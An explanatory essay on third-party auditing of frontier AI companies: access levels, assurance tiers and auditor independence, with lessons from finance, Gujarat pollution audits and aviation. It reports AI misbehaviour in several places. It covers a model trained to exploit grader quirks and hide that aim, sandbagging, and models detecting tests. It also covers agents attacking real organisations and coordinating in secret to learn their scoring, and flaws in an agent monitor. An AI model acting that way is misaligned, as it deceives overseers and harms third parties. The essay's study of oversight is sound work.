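# Can third-party auditing reduce catastrophic risk from AI?

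## What is a third-party AI audit, and how could it prevent a catastrophe?

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks an AI company's systems, working practices and safety claims. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which build AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. Audits can reassure customers or help insurers set prices, but their most ambitious purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. This is the risk of mass death or comparable harm, caused either by someone misusing an AI system or by the system acting in ways nobody intended.

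An AI audit can include both evaluation and verification, and it ends in a judgement that other people can rely on. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. Verification confirms that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as verifying developers' safety and security claims, and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Most outside testing does not meet this definition. The paper found that, up to December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, which means they could only send a model inputs and read its outputs.

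The "relevant standards" for AI audits are not yet settled. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established rules, but Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, argues that checking compliance is ideal where good rules exist, but that the rules in many areas of AI are still emerging, so auditors must also look for dangers that no rule yet describes.

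### Who does the work

Several kinds of organisation already do some third-party auditing. METR, a research group funded by donations, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission, and that a separate team would build products for monitoring AI agents.

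Governments test models too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, covers the institute's research on more than 30 frontier systems. Brundage and colleagues credit the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

Commercial assurance firms such as Schellman are moving into AI auditing from cybersecurity. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors, and she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a different role. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that, as Fortune (2026) put it, AI companies should not grade their own homework.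 AVERI plans some pilot audits, but it is a research institute, and Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not exactly trying to be the auditor.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that nobody has settled which of these bodies should become the recognised evaluators. This is somewhat urgent because six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) noted that it includes no date for finishing the work.

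### Apollo Research's theory of change

A theory of change explains the steps by which an activity should produce its result. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) gives an early and detailed one for this field. It reasons backwards from harm to its causes. An AI system affects the world through its behaviour, so preventing a harmful effect requires intervening on something that causes the behaviour.

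Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, who worked out this causal chain, list nine such causes. The chain begins with governance. A company's institutions, and the rules around it, shape how it designs its training runs, how it plans to deploy its systems and how well it secures them. The design of a training run determines the data and the effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of its use. Learning turns these into a mechanistic structure, the algorithms inside the trained network. That structure gives the system its capabilities (what it could do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). The chain ends with the system's affordances, the resources and opportunities to act on the world that it has at a given moment, such as an internet connection, a tool for running code or a large number of users.

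The danger from an AI system grows with its affordances, such as internet access, as well as its capabilities. A system that knows how to browse the web cannot do so without a connection. Once connected, it may also gain new abilities, as when a model that fails at adding six-digit numbers finds an online calculator. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to extend a system's affordances. That includes releasing it to the public and connecting an unfinished model to the internet during training, which a scheme that tests only finished products would miss.

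Apollo Research places five kinds of audit along the chain:

- AI system evaluations look at capabilities and propensities and, as far as the tools allow, at the structure that produces them.
- Training design audits examine the data, the effective compute and the plan for a training run, so that dangerous capabilities do not arise in the first place.
- Deployment audits ask who will get access to a system and with what tools, to stop a developer from deliberately giving it too much reach.
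- Security audits deal with reach that a system gains by accident, through theft, leaks or its own escape.
- Governance audits cover the institutions that make these decisions, including regulators and the auditors themselves.

Audits can reduce risk most directly by catching a dangerous system before it can do damage. They need not be perfect, since finding even some of the flaws helps.

Auditing could also help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Without good tests, a developer may first learn that a powerful system is misaligned when it causes a disaster, so the first attempt has to succeed. With tests that expose misalignment during training, the developer can withhold the system, change the method and test again. Apollo Research calls this turning a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one, and it is how engineers make progress on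 most other problems. This only works if the tests are good. If a model behaves well only because it recognises an evaluation, the developer wrongly counts it as a success, and each further round may favour models that are good at passing tests.

Audits can also give regulators evidence. If an audit shows that a real system can hack at a superhuman level, or manipulate its users out of large sums, officials might require safety measures or slow development. Finally, a second audit can catch dangerous systems that the first missed. If two audits each miss half of all dangerous systems and their errors are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. The second adds very little if it uses the same tests as the first. It also helps if the auditors are outsiders, because staff reviewers may soften a finding to avoid slowing down their colleagues.

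Apollo Research acknowledged that auditing has limits. Tests of behaviour can prove that a dangerous capability is present but not that it is absent, since a better prompt might still bring it out. Developers may train systems, deliberately or not, to pass the tests, and even without such training, the systems that survive testing may be those best at deception. Auditors can tell that a system is unsafe well before they can tell how to fix it. The other limits come from people and institutions. A weak audit can create false confidence, and a developer may deliberately use one to hide problems. Developers may neglect their own safety work because they expect auditors to catch the problems, or use the auditor to deflect blame after an accident. Auditors who depend on a few customers have reason to please them. Audits may also fail to prevent harm if developers are free to ignore the recommendations.

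For the theory to work at all, eight assumptions have to hold, and the two most demanding are about law. Regulators must require outside audits and must choose the auditors, because developers left to choose will drive down the cost of audits and, with it, the standard of safety. Particular findings must also trigger particular actions. If they do not, Apollo Research wrote, "there is not much point in doing audits." The rest of the list is more technical:

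- Researchers can align AI systems by working on present ones, without sudden leaps in capability that defeat every test at once.
- Audits stay affordable.
- A system cannot escape during training, before anyone has audited it.
- Only a few organisations can build the most powerful systems.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, makes progress.
- Developers do not train against the audits.

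The legal assumptions look the weakest in December 2026, with the six companies about to hire their own auditors. The idea that no danger arises before an audit also looks weaker after July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a final model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It now holds that meaningful outside testing needs embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access equivalent to an employee's.

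### Related proposals

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published in May 2023 by a team led by Google DeepMind researchers with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, made the case for testing whether AI models could cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to. The paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. The results should inform whether a developer starts, delays or pauses a training run, how it deploys the model, what it reports and how tightly it secures the system. External auditors can supply some of these tests but cannot replace the developer's own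 staff, who know the design better and have deeper access. Shevlane and colleagues still urged policymakers to make external audits mandatory, and suggested that in a mature regime a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator. They called evaluation necessary but insufficient, because nobody can foresee every path to disaster and a model that detects a test could behave well on purpose.

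*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) treats governance as partly an information problem, because users and policymakers cannot make good decisions about systems they know only through the developer. Outsiders can verify what a company says and find problems that it has missed or preferred not to look for. The paper recalls that tobacco firms hid evidence of harm for about fifty years. It lists six requirements for outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to risk, independence, resources and expertise. Independence is the most concrete. The developer has to give up some control over who does the scrutiny and for what pay, which questions and methods they use, what they may see, and where the results go. In practice, whoever controls access can block the scrutiny. The searching attitude fits the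 word "audit" less well. The paper suggests that outside scrutinisers may resemble scientists more than auditors, because they should try to break a model rather than compare it with best practice. For frontier models at the time, it recommended at least six months of such work before deployment.

The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes auditing the whole company rather than just a model. An auditor may correctly find that a company's flagship chatbot is well controlled, but that finding could mislead people if the company is running a riskier, unexamined model internally. Because no audit can examine everything, the paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

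| Level | What it requires | What an auditor could conclude | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents and interviews | A three-week test found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
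| 2: moderate | Several months or more; partial access to model internals; safety documents, decision records and interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up on repetition, and it followed its release rules for this deployment | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access (the ability to inspect a model's internal workings) to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size has taken place | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
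| 4: very high | Continuous work by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with much uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits, and thought level 2 was achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. This matters a good deal for catastrophic risk, because levels 1 and 2 mostly catch error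 and sloppiness, and a company that set out to deceive its auditors could probably get past both.

Agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anderljung co-wrote all three papers and staff of METR and Apollo Research helped write the last. The three papers and Apollo Research's theory offer arguments and designs, but no measurements of how much harm audits have prevented.

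### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that frontier developers make 100 releases, of which 10 would cause grave harm if nothing intervened. Auditors detect half of the dangerous ones, which makes 5. They report 80% of what they detect, or 4. Companies or regulators act on half of those reports, and so 2 harms never happen. The share of harm averted is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%.

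Each factor is a separate empirical question: how much outsiders can detect, whether they are independent enough to report it, and what obliges a company to act. Because the factors multiply, a weakness in one limits what the others can achieve. Perfect detection would raise the number of averted harms only from 2 to 4, and so would ensuring that companies act on every report. Improving one factor can also weaken another. For example, an evaluator who works in the company's offices may see more but become reluctant to criticise it.

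The sum also leaves out the effects of clean reports. In this example, 6 dangerous releases get a clean report, 5 because the auditors missed the danger and 1 because they found it but did not report it. If clean reports lead companies to drop precautions that would have prevented 2 other harms, those harms cancel the gain from auditing.

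## Can outside auditors detect a dangerous AI system?

Auditors' ability to detect a dangerous AI system depends first on how much access the company gives them. Most have had only black-box access, meaning they can query the system and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this is too little. Nobody can try every possible input to a language model, so black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter that someone who steals the model could remove. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

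White-box access gives auditors the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input), and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. A program can use the gradients to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, and auditors can examine the activations for knowledge that does not appear in the model's answers. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to see whether it has hidden dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning matters for catastrophic risk because anyone who stole the weights could do it too.

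Auditors also benefit from what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, internal test results and details of how the company uses the system. Knowing what the company has already tested lets auditors focus on what it missed, and they can use the training data to trace a flaw to its source.

Companies worry that such access could leak their models or trade secrets. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that the paper calls unsubstantiated. The paper proposes letting auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work in secure rooms, under legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries. These measures protect models from theft better than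 they protect trade secrets, because auditors will remember what they learn about how a company trains its models, and a contract can only punish them for disclosing it.

### An experiment with a planted objective

To test how much access helps auditors, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 quirks for these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and added documents describing them to the training data. They trained the model to exploit some of the quirks, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. They then trained it to conceal the aim when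 asked about it.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but the fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

This result fits the case against black-box audits, but it comes from only one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which helped more. The data also described the quirks openly, which might not be true of an aim that arose by accident. Real auditors also have a harder job because they do not know in advance that there is something to find.

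### What tests can show

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but, as Apollo Research acknowledged, it can't prove that the model doesn't have one. A model with the ability may still fail because the prompt was poor, or because the testers allowed too little computing time or left out a tool that a determined user would add. It may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

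Repeating the test many times can still miss rare failures. Suppose a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 independent trials. Auditors can then be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, or 3 divided by the number of trials. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate below that limit could still mean up to about 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use.

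Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing models on easier tasks. A model that cannot do the simple parts of a dangerous job presumably cannot do the whole job. This argument works only while models fail the tests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models now score so well on its best task-based tests of whether they can automate AI research that the tests no longer set a useful upper limit on their abilities.

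Another weakness of tests of a model's intentions is that models can often recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, not far below the human score of 0.92, and models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

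An accident at Britain's AI Security Institute shows how hard test results can be to interpret. In July 2026 the institute ran cybersecurity tests with internet access on and important safety filters off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. When the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident*, 2026). Their better conduct may therefore reflect better values, or only a better ability to recognise tests. Asking the model about such attacks was also a poor guide to its behaviour. When asked separately, Mythos 5 often said that such an attack would be harmful, yet it attacked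 just as often after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person.

One partial remedy is to study what models do in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test, but the companies hold the records of that work.

### Evidence before verification

Access does not help auditors much if companies' claims are too vague to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also thinks no company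 has made public claims that cover all the important questions.

Cotra therefore wants outsiders to produce evidence before they verify anything. They should form hypotheses about the risk, look for inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves. Competing companies could learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists with no stake in the industry could join the argument about standards. Publication would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

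Her argument is strongest for broad claims, such as that a model has no dangerous aims. Narrower claims can be precise enough to check, and METR has caught errors in some of them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The case relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

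### What deep access has found

The reviews became more thorough during 2026, though the first of the autumn was still fairly light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove non-public information from it, but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

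Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. After a pilot review in 2025, METR had already warned that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. A low risk rating from METR is therefore an informed opinion about a cooperative developer. This particular rating also depends on what the models cannot yet do, so it becomes less reassuring as they improve.

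METR's next study found that Anthropic's models were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

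METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI that speeds up its own development could leave less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

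Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since a report that helped competitors move faster might increase the danger it was meant to measure. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, which Cotra wanted to avoid. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, as Bot Mutiny reported.

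Even so, the access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its reviewers, which nobody could have discovered by querying the models. The public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2 and an admission that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

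Later work at Anthropic may be easier for readers to judge. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November study, by contrast, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

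OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

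OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. These projects have not yet produced findings, but they address evaluation awareness because the assessors can see records of training and internal use as well as tests.

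There is already some evidence that outsiders can find flaws in OpenAI's defences. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks probing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

### Investigating after the event

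Investigators who arrive after an accident have the advantage of knowing what to look for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

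This report came closer to Cotra's ideal than the November study. Cotra, one of the report's three investigators, thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

However, the inquiry was narrow, concentrating on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's own researchers traced the agents' habit of leaving notes for one another back to early May, according to Nolan. METR has since called for deeper inquiries to establish, for example, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. Because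 such an inquiry follows an accident, it can help prevent another only if the first is survivable.

### Government testers

Government testing of unreleased models began with voluntary commitments. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute. The United States set up its own institute within its standards agency. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

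In August 2026, officials and companies agreed on another voluntary American framework, under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published the text, so what is known comes from Nolan and other reporters. Various officials, rather than a single agency, will run the reviews. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, even though Chinese companies are releasing powerful ones.

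Officials reportedly asked for models as close as possible to launch. Tests at that stage are more relevant to what the public will use, but they come too late to catch dangers that arise during training or internal use. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved an unreleased model. The framework may reduce this risk during the review, because it would reportedly limit company employees' access to the model for that period.

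Governments can test models against secret knowledge, which private auditors generally cannot do. To judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerously accurate, a tester needs classified information. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting in 2024. Intelligence agencies can likewise compare a model's hacking skills with methods and threats that they do not disclose. But outsiders may be unable to check this work. A presidential order in June 2026 lets officials classify the benchmarking process used to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

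## Can auditors stay independent of the companies they audit?

A company that hires its own auditor can influence the result without asking anyone to lie. It can choose a lenient firm, set narrow questions and switch auditors the next year if it dislikes the findings. An auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to resolve every doubt in the client's favour. This bias is usually called auditor capture.

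Fees are only one reason auditors may lose their independence. An AI company also decides who may see its unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator who loses that access has much less to publish, so even a charity that takes no money from AI companies has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Personal ties can also bias auditors, even sincere ones. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

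Having only a few clients makes these problems worse. An accounting firm with 500 equal clients loses 0.2% of its revenue when one leaves, but a firm with five loses 20%. METR earns no revenue from the five AI companies it has worked with, but it could lose a similar share of its access if one stopped working with it.

### Lessons from finance

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron was using outside partnerships to hide debts and losses. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account, even though the firm's reputation was worth far more than Enron's fees. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, whose staff had shredded documents about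 the audit, collapsed the next year.

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the financial crisis of 2008, because the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. Those downgrades may reflect bad forecasting rather than bias, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer stronger evidence of bias. The first found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. The second compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if large clients have more influence.

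After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the audited company still pays. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that inspects samples of auditors' work and can fine or ban them. Three former heads of the American securities regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not agree.

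The inspections seem to have helped. Some countries did not let the board's inspectors in, so *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors could be inspected with those whose auditors could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in financial controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, a sign that investors trusted the figures more. But auditors have tried to cheat the inspectors. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect.

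### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when companies lose control over their auditors. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. The rules for auditors seemed strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than the cost of measuring the pollution properly, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

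The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. The researchers left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other 233 they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
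- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to their accuracy, as measured by these re-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from changed incentives and not just from better auditors.

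The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy payments had some effect of their own. Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but the re-checks have been harder to establish. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which supported the study, reported that officials were still reviewing the audits themselves rather than having experts repeat the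 readings on site. Two other Indian states considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

The payment scheme could carry over to AI. A regulator could charge frontier developers a levy, use it to pay auditors and choose who audits whom, which is close to what Apollo Research proposed in 2023. Random assignment would be harder because it needs many interchangeable auditors, and frontier AI has only a few, with different specialities. Choosing at random among three organisations that all need the goodwill of the same companies would not make them much more independent.

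Re-checking is the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy in AI auditing. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, the auditors and re-checkers in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures. If an auditor's readings were consistently lower than the re-checker's, bias was the likely explanation. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring misalignment. If one team finds an AI system safe and another disagrees, the first may have been lenient, but the second may have used better prompts, or the system may have recognised one of the tests and behaved differently.

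A second team could still re-check narrower claims, for example by repeating a capability test under the same conditions or recounting the incidents in a company's logs. But a bonus for accuracy on these claims would give auditors more reason to work on questions with checkable answers and less reason to investigate whether a system might turn against its developers.

### Inspectors in aviation and nuclear power

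Inspectors work inside the company in both aviation and nuclear power, but they have different employers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the plane's flight-control software from the FAA. They also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees with certification duties reported undue pressure.

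Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants also work on site, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them, limits how long they stay at one plant, and can order a reactor to shut down. The plants' owners review one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The owners have a strong reason to be strict, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid.

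The embedded evaluators now starting work at Anthropic and OpenAI fall between these models. Unlike Boeing's certifiers, they do not work for the company they are checking, but no regulator backs them, and the company can end the arrangement.

### Audit-washing

A captured or careless auditor can make a company look safer than it is. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) calls this audit-washing and says any audit regime should specify who does the audit, what it covers and by what standard. HireVue, an American company that sells software for assessing job applicants, shows why the scope matters. In 2021 it announced that an outside audit had found its assessments fair, but the audit had covered only one use of its products, the ready-made tests for early-career applicants.

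Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and that much depends on how the law treats outsiders who have no contract with the company. These outsiders need access and protection from retaliation, and someone has to oversee the auditors. The six companies' promise to the White House does not specify how independent their auditors must be.

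### The dispute over METR

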